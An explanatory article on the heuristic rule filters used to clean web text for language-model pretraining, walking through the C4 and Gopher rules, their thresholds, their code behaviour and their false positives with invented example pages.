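# Heuristic rule filters in language-model pretraining data: the C4 and Gopher cleaning rules

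## What are heuristic filters, and why is web text filtered before training?

A heuristic filter is a short hand-written test of a text's surface form rather than its meaning. People who assemble training data for language models run such tests over billions of web pages and discard what fails, such as a line that does not end in a full stop, a page with fewer than 50 words, or a page full of hash signs. The two best-known sets of rules come from C4, a corpus that Google built in 2019, and Gopher, a model that DeepMind presented in 2021. Builders of later corpora have copied both.

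### Where the text comes from

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for every token that might come next. A token is the unit of text the model reads, a word or part of a word. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to make these predictions from a huge body of text called the corpus. Shorter stages then train the model on instructions or particular tasks.

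Developers measure pretraining corpora in tokens, and a corpus can contain trillions of them. The Allen Institute for AI pretrained the models in *Olmo 3* (2025) on 5.9 trillion tokens from web pages, academic PDFs, code and other sources. The company Reflection gives a figure of 23.8 trillion tokens for its model Beam in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

Few sources other than the web can supply text on that scale. Crawling it takes money and expertise, so many builders start from the free archive of Common Crawl, a nonprofit that Gil Elbaz founded in 2007. According to Common Crawl's *About* page, the archive goes back to 2008, exceeds 10 petabytes, and gains a new crawl about once a month. The page also cites a Mozilla Foundation study of 47 large language models from 2019 to 2023, which found that at least 64% were trained on filtered versions of this data. The August 2026 crawl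 alone holds 2.14 billion pages, as Paris, Nagel and colleagues (2026) report in *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*.

Common Crawl releases each crawl as both WARC and WET files. WARC files hold each page's full HTML and the technical headers the server sent with it. WET files hold plain text that Common Crawl has already extracted from the HTML. They are far smaller (5.84 tebibytes compressed for August 2026, against 84.78 for the WARC files) and quicker to use.

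Common Crawl's WET files of extracted text can include navigation menus, although its *Web Archiving File Formats Explained* (2024) describes them as containing only a page's body text. The sample in Common Crawl's *Get Started* guide comes from Wikipedia's article on Saturn. After the title, it lists menu items such as "Jump to content", "Main menu", "Random article" and "Donate", and contains nothing about the planet.

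In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) found that models trained on text freshly extracted from WARC files clearly beat models trained on WET text. They tested each step in building FineWeb, a 15-trillion-token corpus, by ablation, which means training otherwise identical models with and without the step. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) compared two extraction programs with WET on a score where 0 means guessing and 100 means every answer right. Text from the programs scored 24.1 and 24.5, and WET text scored 20.7. Li and colleagues also point out that C4 came from WET files. Google's rules therefore had to remove a good deal of menu text that a stricter extractor would have left out.

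### What a page looks like after extraction

Here is an invented page, a plumber's advice on a dripping tap, roughly as a careless extractor would deliver it:

```
Home
Repairs
Shop
Contact
We use cookies to improve your experience.
Accept all
How to fix a dripping tap
Turn off the water under the sink before you start. Open the tap to let the pipe drain, and put the plug in so that no screw can fall down the hole.
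Most drips come from a worn washer. Unscrew the handle, lift out the valve, and take the old washer to the shop so that you can match its size.
3 comments
worked first time, thank you
mine still drips, check the valve seat for scratches too
Great post!
Reply
Share
```

A human reader skips to the two paragraphs without noticing the rest, but a model in pretraining is trained on all the text, so it learns to predict "Accept all" just as it learns to predict "worn washer".

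That wastes computation. Li and colleagues estimate the computation in a training run as 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens. Text quality doesn't affect this estimate, so a token from a cookie notice takes as much computation as one from an essay. One of their standard runs, which trains a model of 6.9 billion parameters on 138 billion tokens, takes about 3,700 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip. If one token in ten came from menus and notices, about 370 of those hours would go to processing them.

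Junk may also harm the model directly. Penedo and colleagues write that training on "unnatural" text, such as gibberish and boilerplate, can lower a model's performance, possibly because people rarely use the model on such text later. Some of this text is very common. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) cites the Pile team's finding that the most frequent 13-token sequences in that earlier corpus were repeated characters, including a string of dashes that occurred 11 million times.

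Penedo and colleagues found that a first round of cleaning raised their models' scores. That round combined the Gopher rules with a blocklist of web addresses and a language filter, so the gain can't be attributed to the rules alone. Researchers also disagree about how much cleaning very large models need.

Filtering too much leaves too little text for training, because pretraining usually makes only one or a few passes over the corpus. *FLUX* (2026), which presents a newer cleaning pipeline, calls balancing tokens kept against quality gained the main challenge with heuristic filters.

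### The pipeline

Builders chain several filters together, and the typical order runs as follows.

1. **Text extraction.** A program pulls the readable text out of the HTML and drops as much of the menus and page furniture as it can.
2. **Address blocklist.** The builder discards pages whose web address appears on a list, usually a list of pornographic sites.
3. **Language identification.** A small, fast model estimates the probability that a page is in the wanted language, and pages below a set value go (0.65 for English in FineWeb).
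4. **Heuristic rules.** Hand-written tests delete lines or whole pages by their surface form.
5. **Deduplication.** Software finds identical or nearly identical passages and pages, and the builder keeps one copy.
6. **Quality classifier.** A trained model scores each remaining page, and the builder keeps the pages with the best scores.

Albalak and colleagues warn that not every pipeline has every step and that the order can vary. Several well-known corpora, including Gopher's, were built without a quality classifier. Penedo and colleagues applied the Gopher rules before deduplication and tested the C4 rules only after it.

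Li and colleagues began with 200 billion documents and kept 1.4% of them. Language, address and heuristic filters together removed 80.1%, deduplication removed another 6.2%, and the classifier removed another 12.3%. All these percentages are shares of the original 200 billion. The classifier removed about nine in ten of the documents that reached it.

The crude steps come early because there are so many pages to process. Albalak and colleagues cite a speed of 1,000 documents a second on a single processor core for one widely used language identifier. At that speed, one core would take about 25 days to process the whole August 2026 crawl, and a thousand cores would take a little over half an hour. Counting the words on a page should be no slower. Evaluating every page with a large language model would be much slower, so builders who want to use such methods benefit from reducing the number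 of pages first.

### Rules and thresholds

Albalak and colleagues split every filter into two parts, a measurement and a way of acting on it. For a heuristic rule the measurement v(x) turns a text x into a number, and the builder picks a threshold t, the number at which the rule switches from keeping to removing. A minimum-length rule keeps x if v(x) ≥ t, with v(x) the number of words and t equal to, say, 50. Rules against an excess, such as too many symbols, turn the sign round. They sort the measurements into five families:

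| Family | What the rule measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Item count | Number of words, lines or sentences | Delete pages with fewer than 50 words |
| Repetition count | How often a word, line or sequence recurs | Delete lines with the same word more than four times in a row |
| Existence | Whether something occurs at all | Delete lines that start with "sign-in" |
| Ratio | One quantity as a share of another | Delete pages with more than one hash sign per ten words |
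| Statistics | An average or a spread | Delete code files with lines averaging over 100 characters |

Almost all heuristic rules are deterministic. A rule with a 50-word minimum always removes a 49-word page and keeps a 50-word page, even though one word makes no meaningful difference to the quality of the prose.

A line-level rule deletes single lines from a page, while a document-level rule keeps or deletes the whole page. C4's line-level terminal punctuation rule deletes every line that does not end in a full stop, exclamation mark, question mark or closing quotation mark. It would delete 11 of the 15 lines on the plumber's page, including the menu, which the rule is meant to remove, but also the heading and the tip about the valve seat. The two paragraphs would stay, but so would "Great post!" and the cookie notice, because both end in accepted punctuation.

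The removal share is the percentage of text that a rule deletes. It can vary widely with the unit counted, so it is hard to interpret without knowing the unit. Here the rule deletes 31 of 101 words (31%), 73% of the lines and none of the pages. Corpus builders mostly give removal shares in tokens, characters or pages.

The order of the rules matters too. Suppose the plumber had written only the second paragraph. The page would then have 69 words, enough to pass a 50-word minimum. But if the terminal punctuation rule runs first, only 38 words remain, and the same minimum deletes the page. Some builders deliberately let line-level removals decide whether the whole page is kept. In RefinedWeb, a corpus from 2023, a page is deleted if the line-level rules remove more than 5% of it, as Albalak and colleagues describe. RefinedWeb's line-level rules differed from C4's, but a 5% limit applied after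 the terminal punctuation rule would delete the plumber's page.

### Rules and classifiers

Unlike a rule, a quality classifier learns from examples which text to keep. Li and colleagues trained theirs on about 400,000 documents. Half were examples of text they wanted more of, namely instructions with answers and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. The other half were a sample of ordinary filtered web text. The classifier learned which words and word pairs distinguished the two halves and scored every page in the pool, and Li and colleagues kept the top 10%. Such a classifier can catch what *FLUX* calls semantically weak content, text that is clean in form but has little to offer, which heuristic rules alone cannot reliably remove. However, nobody can identify a single reason why the classifier rejected a page, whereas anyone can apply the terminal punctuation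 rule by hand and see what it removes. The score also depends on the examples chosen, so it does not measure quality in any deep sense. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) defines quality as a classifier's predicted usefulness for pretraining, which is itself only a proxy for benchmark scores (results on fixed sets of test questions).

### Whose mistake is a mistake?

A false positive is a text that a rule removes but the corpus builder would have wanted to keep. Which removals count as false positives therefore depends on what the corpus is for, and builders seldom write that down. The tip about the valve seat looks like a false positive, because it is useful, a person wrote it, and it was removed for lacking a full stop. But a builder who wants only edited prose would count its removal as a success. Albalak and colleagues concede that "high-quality" has no settled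 definition for pretraining data, and that nobody yet knows which surface features of a text lead to the best models.

Finding false positives is also slow, because a builder must either read samples of what the rule deleted and kept, or train a model and test it. Albalak and colleagues observe that many builders accept the loss of good text as long as enough text remains. This is reasonable for someone with trillions of tokens to spare. But a rule deletes the same kind of writing from every page, so choosing a rule about form also means deciding which kinds of writing belong in the training data. That decision may not be a good one, and people who copy the rules may not know they are making it.

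## What does each C4 rule do?

Google built C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, to pretrain T5, a model that treats every language task as turning one text into another, such as an English sentence into a German one or a news article into a summary. Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019) present both in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*. They wanted to measure how the quality and amount of pretraining text affect a model, but existing corpora were only lightly filtered, not public, or limited to a single field such as news. The team therefore downloaded the WET text of Common Crawl's April 2019 crawl and wrote its own rules.

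They write that most of that text is not natural language but largely gibberish, menus, error messages and duplicates. They add that a good deal of the text is unlikely to help with "any of the tasks we consider", such as offensive language, placeholder text and source code. Those tasks were translation, question answering, summarisation and text classification. Source code had little value for a model that would never have to write any, so deleting it was a sensible choice in 2019. This reasoning doesn't apply to models that are meant to write programs.

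### The order of the tests

Raffel and colleagues list their rules without giving an order, but the published code has one. That code is part of TensorFlow Datasets, Google's library of ready-made datasets. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, has a copy of version 2.3.0 in the file history of its *Dataset Card for C4*. The code runs the following steps in order.

| Step | What triggers it | What the code deletes | Reason in the T5 paper |
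|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Page text over 190,000 characters | Page | Not in the paper |
| 2 | Several pages with the same web address | All copies but one | Not in the paper |
| 3 | A word above a maximum length | Line | Not in the paper |
| 4 | A citation marker, such as "[citation needed]" | The marker only | Some pages come from Wikipedia |
| 5 | No terminal punctuation, or three dots at the end | Line | No separate reason |
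| 6 | Too few words | Line | No separate reason |
| 7 | "lorem ipsum" | Page | Placeholder text |
| 8 | "javascript" | Line | Warnings to switch Javascript on |
| 9 | An opening curly bracket | Page | A sign of program code |
| 10 | One of six phrases, such as "privacy policy" or "use cookies" | Line | Boilerplate notices |
| 11 | A word on the blocklist | Page | Offensive language won't help with the tasks |
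| 12 | Too few sentences left | Page | No separate reason |
| 13 | A line that also occurs elsewhere | Line, then the page if too few sentences remain | Deduplication |
| 14 | Probability of English below 0.99 | Page | Most of the tasks are in English |

The code runs the first line through steps 3 to 11, then the second, and so on. It stops as soon as a line triggers the deletion of the whole page.

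The cap on page length is probably the most important step that the paper omits. The limit is 190,000 characters, or about 32,000 words at six characters a word, including spaces. The cap therefore removes a novel posted on a single web page before the other rules apply.

### Rules that delete lines

The code applies the terminal punctuation rule strictly. It accepts only the straight double quotation mark, so a line of dialogue that ends with a curly one fails. A line that ends with a closing bracket after the full stop also fails. Lines that end in three dots fail too, although their last character is a full stop. Such lines are often teasers that a website has cut short, which may explain the exception.

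Citation markers have to be removed first. Otherwise, any sentence with a footnote number after its full stop would end in a square bracket, and the terminal punctuation rule would delete it. Well-sourced encyclopedia articles would lose the most text.

The Javascript rule targets a notice that many sites show to visitors whose browser has scripts switched off. The code removes any line that contains "javascript", regardless of case, so it also removes "JavaScript first appeared in 1995." from a history of programming. The rule for policy notices works the same way with six phrases, so a news report about a company's privacy policy can lose the lines that name its subject.

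Removing a line can delete a lot of text, because a line of extracted web text often holds a full paragraph. The sample record in Hugging Face's dataset card is an announcement for a barbecue class in Missoula, and three of its four lines contain more than one sentence or a long list of details. A mention of edible cookies that triggered the filter would remove everything else on the same line.

### Rules that delete whole pages

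C4 deletes any page that contains "lorem ipsum", the opening words of the dummy Latin that designers use to fill a layout before the real text arrives. Such a page is probably unfinished, so deleting all of it makes sense. The rule also deletes articles about the history of dummy text, but there can't be many of them.

The curly bracket rule is harder to defend as Raffel and colleagues word it. They write that they removed any page with a curly bracket, on the ground that the character appears in many programming languages "but not in natural text". That is too strong, because mathematicians write sets with curly brackets and people write prose about programming. The code is milder than the description, however. It looks for the bracket only in lines that have already passed the earlier tests. Suppose a page about a museum contains a stray fragment of a script:

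```
function openMap() {
```

This line has no terminal punctuation, so the code deletes it at step 5, before the bracket test, and keeps the rest of the page. An opening curly bracket removes the whole page only when it appears in a line that otherwise looks like prose, such as "Dear {name}, thank you for your order.", and a closing bracket alone has no effect.

A programmer who rebuilt the rule from the paper would therefore get a stricter filter than the published code. If a programming lesson puts its code examples on separate lines, the published code could drop the examples and keep the explanations, but a filter that followed the paper's wording would remove the whole lesson.

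The blocklist rule also deletes a whole page if a single listed word appears in a line that the earlier steps kept. The list is a public collection called the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene or Otherwise Bad Words". A listed word in a menu or an unpunctuated heading doesn't trigger deletion, because the earlier steps remove those lines. The search pattern requires a non-letter character on both sides of the word, so it appears to miss a listed word at the very start of a line. The rule applies regardless of why a word is used, and it affects some groups of writers more than others.

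The code then counts the sentences in the remaining lines, using a standard sentence splitter from a language-processing library. It deletes the page if the total is below the minimum.

### Repeated text and the English test

The paper and the code handle duplicates differently. Raffel and colleagues describe keeping only one copy of any three-sentence span that occurs more than once in the corpus. Version 2.3.0 of the code instead compares whole lines, ignoring capitalization. If a line occurs on more than one page, the code deletes it from all but one of them. It also deletes repeated lines within a page. A comment in the code still mentions "max_window_size", a setting that the function no longer has, so an earlier version probably compared spans of sentences.

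The line rule removes almost every copy of a stock sentence that sits on its own line. The rule in the paper could keep those copies, because the sentence isn't part of a repeated span of three. But the line rule keeps a three-sentence passage that two authors have set inside different paragraphs, which the rule in the paper would treat as a duplicate.

The code uses a fixed but arbitrary calculation on the web addresses to choose which page keeps a repeated line, without checking which page is the original. If an essay appears in full on one site and two other sites each quote a paragraph, the code can delete both paragraphs from the essay and keep them on the sites that quoted them. After these deletions, the code counts sentences again and removes pages that have become too short.

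The English test comes last because, according to a comment in the code, cleaning may change which language predominates. A page stays only if a program called langdetect assigns English a probability of at least 0.99. An English article beneath a long Spanish menu might fail the test as crawled but pass once the menu is removed. This helps only if cleaning removes the text in the other language, so a page whose prose mixes languages is still unlikely to pass.

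### Five words and three sentences, or three and five?

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021), an early study of what C4 contains, gives the minimums as three words a line and five sentences a page. The 2024 survey by Albalak and colleagues gives five words a line and three sentences a page. Somebody has probably swapped the two numbers.

The October 2019 version of the paper by Raffel and colleagues mentions no minimum number of words or sentences, and no rule for citation markers or policy notices. The September 2023 version lists all of these, with minimums of five words and three sentences. Both versions give the size of C4 as about 750 GB. This suggests that the later version describes the same corpus more fully, although Raffel and colleagues may have changed the rules and left the round number as it was.

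Hugging Face also hosts a Dutch adaptation of the same cleaning function, which instead uses three words and five sentences. This is evidence for the pair in Dodge and colleagues, because people who adapt code often leave its numbers alone. But the Dutch adapters also added two Dutch phrases to the list of policy notices and ran their own blocklist over the full page before deleting any lines. Since they changed parts of the function, their file can't establish what Google ran in 2019.

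Five words per line and three sentences per page is the better-supported pair. The people who made the corpus gave these figures in a revision two years after Dodge and colleagues had published the opposite ones. The survey adds little independent support, since its numbers most likely came from the paper. Some doubt remains, and different releases may have used different settings. Anyone who claims to have applied "the C4 rules" should state which pair they used.

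Neither pair is stricter overall. A minimum of five words deletes more short lines, while a minimum of five sentences deletes more short pages. On the plumber's page from the previous section, the filter removes the cookie notice because it includes "use cookies", and "Great post!" because it has only two words. The two remaining paragraphs contain four sentences, so a minimum of three keeps the plumber's advice in the corpus and a minimum of five deletes the whole page.

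### One page through the rules

Take an invented page about a windmill, with minimums of five words and three sentences.

| Line on the page | What happens |
|---|---|
| Please enable JavaScript to view this site. | Deleted, mentions JavaScript |
| Home History Visit | Deleted, no terminal punctuation |
| The windmill at Harrow Fen | Deleted, no terminal punctuation |
| A miller named John Tull built the mill in 1794.[citation needed] | Kept, without the marker |
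| It burned down twice. | Deleted, four words |
| Volunteers rebuilt the cap and sails in 1987, and they grind flour there every May. | Kept |
| Open Sundays, 10 to 4 | Deleted, no terminal punctuation |
| Bring a torch, because the upper floor is dark... | Deleted, ends in three dots |
| Children under five must stay on the ground floor. | Kept |
| Read our privacy policy before you book. | Deleted, mentions a privacy policy |
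| All rights reserved. | Deleted, three words |

Three sentences remain, exactly the minimum. Assuming that no other page contains the same lines and that langdetect is sure of the English, this text enters the corpus:

```
A miller named John Tull built the mill in 1794.
Volunteers rebuilt the cap and sails in 1987, and they grind flour there every May.
Children under five must stay on the ground floor.
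```

The remaining text is clean English, and most of what the rules removed was clutter. But they also removed the heading, which named the page's subject, and the mention of the fires, so nothing explains why the volunteers are rebuilding the mill. A person would notice the gap, but a model in pretraining just learns that the sentence after it follows the sentence before it.

If the author had forgotten the full stop after "ground floor", the terminal punctuation rule would have deleted that line too. Only two sentences would have remained, so the code would have deleted the whole page, including the history of the mill. Pages with many short, loosely punctuated lines run this risk even when some of their lines are good prose.

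Under the other pair of minimums, the page also fails, but only at the second sentence count. "It burned down twice." and "All rights reserved." each have at least three words, so the line rules keep them. The page then has five sentences, which is the minimum, and passes the first count. But "All rights reserved." appears all over the web, so the duplicate rule will almost certainly delete it here. That leaves four sentences, and the second count removes the page.

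### How much text is left?

Raffel and colleagues published their code, but running it costs thousands of dollars, according to Dodge and colleagues. Dodge's team therefore hosted copies of the corpus at three levels of filtering and counted what each one contains.

| Version | Documents | Tokens | Compressed size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without cleaning | 1.1 billion | 1.4 trillion | 2.3 TB |
| All rules except the blocklist | 395 million | 198 billion | 380 GB |
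| C4 with all rules | 365 million | 156 billion | 305 GB |

Cleaning removes about two-thirds of the documents and 89% of the tokens. The average document shrinks from roughly 1,300 tokens to about 430, partly because lines are trimmed and partly because long pages are removed, but the two effects can't be separated using these totals. The blocklist accounts for the difference of 30 million documents and 42 billion tokens between the lower two rows. The pages it removes average about 1,400 tokens, more than three times the average in C4. This is as expected, since a single listed word is enough to remove a page and longer pages are more likely to contain one.

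The uncleaned version has already been through some filtering. Dodge and colleagues describe it as the snapshot's English pages with no other filter, but the pipeline file in Hugging Face's copy of the code includes other filters. Its setting for an uncleaned corpus turns off only the cleaning function and the removal of duplicate lines, so the 190,000-character cap, the limit of one page per address and the 0.99 English test still apply. Common Crawl had also already turned the HTML into text. The figure of 1.4 trillion tokens therefore counts the English web text left after several removals, and doesn't show how much the whole pipeline removes from the April 2019 crawl.

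Page counts in TensorFlow's dataset catalogue support this reading. The catalogue lists 1,064,870,197 pages for the same setting, which rounds to the 1.1 billion in Dodge and colleagues, and 364,978,294 for C4. C4 has 34% as many pages, but even this is not quite the share that survived cleaning. In the uncleaned version, langdetect runs on each whole page, including menus and notices, while in C4 it runs only on the lines that the rules kept. Some pages in C4 may be missing from the uncleaned version because they passed the English test only after cleaning.

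## What does each Gopher rule do?

The Gopher rules measure a page's whole text, then keep or delete the page. C4's code can instead remove individual lines and keep the rest. Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021) describe the Gopher rules in an appendix to *Scaling Language Models*, the paper that presents Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model. DeepMind wrote the rules for MassiveWeb, a collection of web pages it assembled itself, which supplied about 48% of the model's 300 billion training tokens.

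Rae and colleagues consider the vast majority of web text too poor to train on. They mention machine-generated pages, keyword lists meant for search engines, and social media posts that lack context or substance. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023), which adopted the rules, gives a similar list and adds boilerplate and strings of special characters.

### The quality rules

In this table, W is the number of words on the page and L is the number of lines. A page stays only if it passes every test, so a program can stop checking a page at the first failure, as the program in *FLUX* does.

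| Rule | The page stays if | Typical page that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 50 ≤ W ≤ 100,000 | An error message |
| Mean word length | 3 ≤ (characters in all words ÷ W) ≤ 10 | A list of web addresses |
| Hash signs | hash signs ÷ W ≤ 0.1 | A short post with many hashtags |
| Ellipses | ellipses ÷ W ≤ 0.1 | A page of cut-off snippets |
| Bullets | lines starting with a bullet ÷ L ≤ 0.9 | A menu or list of links |
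| Line endings | lines ending in an ellipsis ÷ L ≤ 0.3 | A page of article teasers |
| Letters | words with at least one letter ÷ W ≥ 0.8 | A table of numbers |
| Stop words | it contains at least 2 of *the, be, to, of, and, that, have, with* | A list of keywords |

Rae and colleagues explain the purpose of the rules as a whole and of the stop-word rule, but not of the other rules individually. The other entries in the last column are therefore inferences from what each rule measures.

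Several of the limits are far from ordinary prose. English words average about five letters, well inside the range of 3 to 10. A page's average falls below 3 if there is a space between all the letters, and rises above 10 if the page is mostly web addresses. The maximum of 100,000 words is about three times as long as C4's cap of 190,000 characters, and the average page in MassiveWeb has only about 840 tokens.

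The 50-word minimum is much closer than the maximum to the length of ordinary writing, because many sensible pages are that short. When Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) ran the Gopher rules on a large sample of websites for *AboutMe*, the length limits caught more pages than any other rule.

The letter rule can also remove a page that contains a lot of prose. In a football league table with rows like "Harrow 38 24 8 6 80", only one word in six contains a letter. Twenty such rows hold 100 numbers. Numbers may make up at most a fifth of the page's words, so the page needs at least 500 words to pass, including 380 words of commentary around the table.

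The stop-word rule checks for small grammatical words that are hard to avoid when writing English. Rae and colleagues write that it "adequately deals with" pages that are supposedly English but contain no coherent English text. For example, a language identifier may well label "cheap hotel Paris rooms discount booking" as English, but the phrase contains none of the eight words. The rule doesn't check whether sentences make sense, so a spammer can get past it by adding "the best of" to the phrase.

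The wording of the stop-word rule is ambiguous. "At least two of the following English words" most naturally means two different words, so a page with "the" fifty times and none of the other seven would fail. A program that counts occurrences would keep it. Rae and colleagues also don't say whether capital letters matter. If they do, a notice typed entirely in capitals has no stop words.

Rae and colleagues used Google's SafeSearch filter to find explicit pages. They chose it over a list of banned words like C4's because Dodge and colleagues had shown that such lists remove too much harmless text connected with minority groups.

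### A post with seven hashtags

Suppose a baker publishes this post on a page of its own:

```
We finally opened the bakery on Mill Street this morning. The first loaves sold out before nine, so we are baking again for the afternoon. Thank you to everyone who queued in the rain, and to my sister, who painted the sign. Come and say hello. We close when the last loaf goes. #bakery #bread #sourdough #millstreet #smallbusiness #openingday #baking
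```

The post has seven hash signs and 60 words, counting the hashtags. Its ratio of hash signs to words is 7 ÷ 60 = 0.117, which is above the limit of 0.1, so the hash rule removes the post even though it passes all the other quality rules. With one fewer hashtag, the ratio would be 6 ÷ 59 = 0.102, which is still too high. With two fewer, it would be 5 ÷ 58 = 0.086, and the filter would keep the whole post.

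The baker could also keep all seven hashtags and write ten more words, since 7 ÷ 70 is exactly 0.1 and the rule deletes only pages above the limit. Neither change would make the text noticeably better or worse. The score depends heavily on length, so a long article ending with the same seven hashtags would easily pass this rule.

A ratio of this kind works well on a page that contains only hashtags, where the score is 1. It works badly near the limit, where a few symbols follow real sentences. The rule also counts every hash sign, including those that start comments in several programming languages and those that some writers use to mark headings.

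### The repetition rules

Rae and colleagues give two reasons for removing repetitive pages. They observed that heavy repetition often goes with uninformative content, and they note that repetitive training data may be part of why language models tend to repeat themselves when generating text. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* attributes some repetition to crawling errors.

These rules detect repetition within a page, whereas deduplication mostly compares one page with another. Rae and colleagues also considered ranking pages by the probability an existing language model assigns them, but repetitive text is easy to predict, so this could rank some of the worst pages near the top. Counting repeats avoids that problem and takes much less computation.

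The team set 13 limits, and a page goes if it exceeds any of them.

| Share measured | Limit |
|---|---|
| Repeated lines ÷ all lines | 0.30 |
| Repeated paragraphs ÷ all paragraphs | 0.30 |
| Characters in repeated lines ÷ all characters | 0.20 |
| Characters in repeated paragraphs ÷ all characters | 0.20 |
| Characters in the most frequent 2-word sequence ÷ all characters | 0.20 |
| The same for 3-word sequences | 0.18 |
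| The same for 4-word sequences | 0.16 |
| Characters in all duplicated 5-word sequences ÷ all characters | 0.15 |
| The same for 6-word sequences | 0.14 |
| The same for 7-word sequences | 0.13 |
| The same for 8-word sequences | 0.12 |
| The same for 9-word sequences | 0.11 |
| The same for 10-word sequences | 0.10 |

**Lines and paragraphs.** Rae and colleagues count both lines and characters to catch many short repeats as well as a few long ones. If a forum page has 40 lines and 15 of them just read "Reply", 14 are repeats. The share of repeated lines is 0.35, so the page fails, although the repeats contain very few characters. If a 20-line page prints one long paragraph twice, only one line is a repeat. But if that copy holds a quarter of the page's characters, the character limit of 0.20 removes the page.

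The paragraph rules do the same with larger blocks. They depend on the extraction program marking where paragraphs end, for instance with a blank line. If the program uses single line breaks throughout, a paragraph is either the same as a line or the whole page, and the paragraph rules add nothing useful.

For each length of two, three and four words, the program finds the **most frequent sequence** on the page and calculates its share of the page's characters. If the sequence occurs c times and has m characters, and the page has C characters, the share is c × m ÷ C.

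This measurement is good at catching keyword spam. "Cheap flights" has 12 letters, so nine mentions on a page of 500 letters give 9 × 12 ÷ 500 = 0.216, above the limit of 0.20. Normal prose rarely comes close to the limit. On a page of 1,000 five-letter words, which has 5,000 letters, "of the" would have to appear more than 200 times to exceed it.

**All duplicated sequences.** For sequences of five to ten words, the program adds up every sequence that occurs more than once, not just the most frequent one. A 12-word delivery notice that appears twice on a page, for example, contains eight overlapping five-word sequences, starting at its first word, its second and so on. Adding up their lengths would give 40 words for a 12-word notice, so Rae and colleagues specify that overlapping characters count only once.

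The published rules don't specify whether the original counts as well as the copy. If both count and the words are of similar length, the share is 24 ÷ 150 = 0.16, which is above the limit of 0.15. If only the later copy counts, the share is 0.08 and the notice breaks none of the six limits. Two programs could therefore use the same published thresholds, yet one would remove this page and the other would keep it.

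The limits fall from 0.15 for five-word sequences to 0.10 for ten-word sequences. Longer sequences need lower limits for their rules to have any effect. Every duplicated ten-word sequence is made of duplicated five-word sequences, so the share for ten words can never be larger than the share for five. If every limit were 0.15, the other five rules would be redundant, because the five-word rule would catch every page they caught. This doesn't explain why the limits fall by exactly 0.01 at each step.

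### A song with a chorus

A song has three four-line verses, each followed by the same four-line chorus. The full lyrics have 24 lines. The second and third choruses repeat eight lines, so the share of repeated lines is 8 ÷ 24 = 0.33. This is above the limit of 0.30, so the rule deletes the song.

This calculation counts only the later copies. If the first chorus also counts as duplicated, the share rises to 12 ÷ 24 = 0.50, so the song fails either way. It also breaks the paragraph limit, because two of its six blocks are repeats. If all the lines are about equally long, a third of the characters are repeated, which breaks both 0.20 character limits and all six limits for duplicated sequences.

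Raising the limit on repeated lines would therefore not let the song pass. Even a shorter version with three verses and two choruses fails. Its share of repeated lines is 4 ÷ 20 = 0.20, which is below 0.30, but a 0.20 share of duplicated text exceeds every limit for sequences of five to ten words. Because the limit for ten-word sequences is 0.10, a song that repeats a four-line chorus once needs at least 40 lines to pass.

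Whether a lyrics page passes Gopher's repetition rules can depend more on how the lyrics were typed than on the song itself. If the transcriber types the chorus once and then writes "Chorus" where it returns, almost all of the repetition disappears and the page can pass. A page that prints the lyrics in full can also pass if a long enough essay follows them, because the essay lowers every share of repeated text that the rules measure.

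Deleting the song does little to serve the rules' purpose, since the songwriter repeated the chorus deliberately and the verses are original. But a program that counts repeated lines can't distinguish a chorus from a cookie notice that a faulty crawler saved three times.

### Whole pages or single lines?

The Gopher rules keep or remove whole pages without editing them, so they can leave clutter in the pages they keep. The plumber's page from the first section has 101 words, several stop words and no repeated lines, so it passes all the rules. They keep the two paragraphs of advice and the tip about the valve seat, but they also keep "Accept all", "Reply" and the rest of the menu. C4's terminal punctuation rule removes that clutter, but it also removes the tip.

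On other pages the Gopher rules remove much more than C4 does. Suppose a magazine's web page has an article of eight long paragraphs, followed by four one-line teasers for other articles, each ending in an ellipsis. Four of the 12 lines end in an ellipsis, a share of 0.33, so the Gopher rule would delete the whole page. C4 would delete only the four teasers.

Line counts cause this problem because they give a three-word teaser as much weight as a 200-word paragraph. Some builders delete a page if the terminal punctuation rule removes over half of its lines. *DeGenTWeb* (2026), a study of websites that consist mainly of machine-generated text, drops this test because boilerplate made it reject many valid texts. It still deletes the unpunctuated lines but no longer rejects a page for having too many of them.

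Any rule that counts lines also depends on the program that extracts the text. Rae and colleagues wrote their own, which selected blocks of text by their place in the HTML and kept line breaks, indentation and bullet points. Their limits for bullets and repeated lines applied to text in that form. Another program might drop the bullets or keep more of the menu, which would change the page's score under the same rule.

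Anyone using both sets of rules also has to choose which to apply first, because C4's line deletions can leave a page below Gopher's 50-word minimum, as they did with the one-paragraph version of the plumber's page.

### Where do the numbers come from?

Rae and colleagues don't explain why they set the minimum length at 50 words or the maximum share of repeated lines at 0.30. Many of the numbers are round, and the limits for word sequences fall in even steps, by 0.02 for the most frequent ones and by 0.01 for duplicated ones. The team seem to have chosen these values by judgement rather than by searching for the best ones, though they may have examined many pages first. Penedo and colleagues later chose thresholds more systematically.

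The paper does give evidence that filtering helped. Rae and colleagues trained models of 1.4 billion parameters on MassiveWeb at successive stages of processing and measured their loss on three tasks, including predicting summaries and words from book passages. Loss is lower when a model predicts text better. They write that applying the quality filters to the raw extracted text "dramatically improves" the results, and deduplication brought a further substantial gain.

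This is good evidence for filtering MassiveWeb with the rules as a group, but not for any individual rule or threshold, because the team reports no experiment that removes or changes just one. A different minimum length might have worked just as well, and some of the rules might have contributed nothing.

The experiment also couldn't measure the harm of discarding text. To save time, the team cut every version of the data to 5 GB, or roughly 1.2 billion tokens, so the filtered and unfiltered versions were the same size no matter how many pages the rules had deleted.

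Comparing datasets at equal size was a fair test for Gopher because DeepMind had more text than it needed. About 144 billion of the model's 300 billion training tokens came from MassiveWeb, which contains 506 billion tokens after filtering, so the team could lose millions of good pages and still have enough. Someone who needs every usable token must weigh better text against having less of it, and a comparison at equal size doesn't measure that trade-off.

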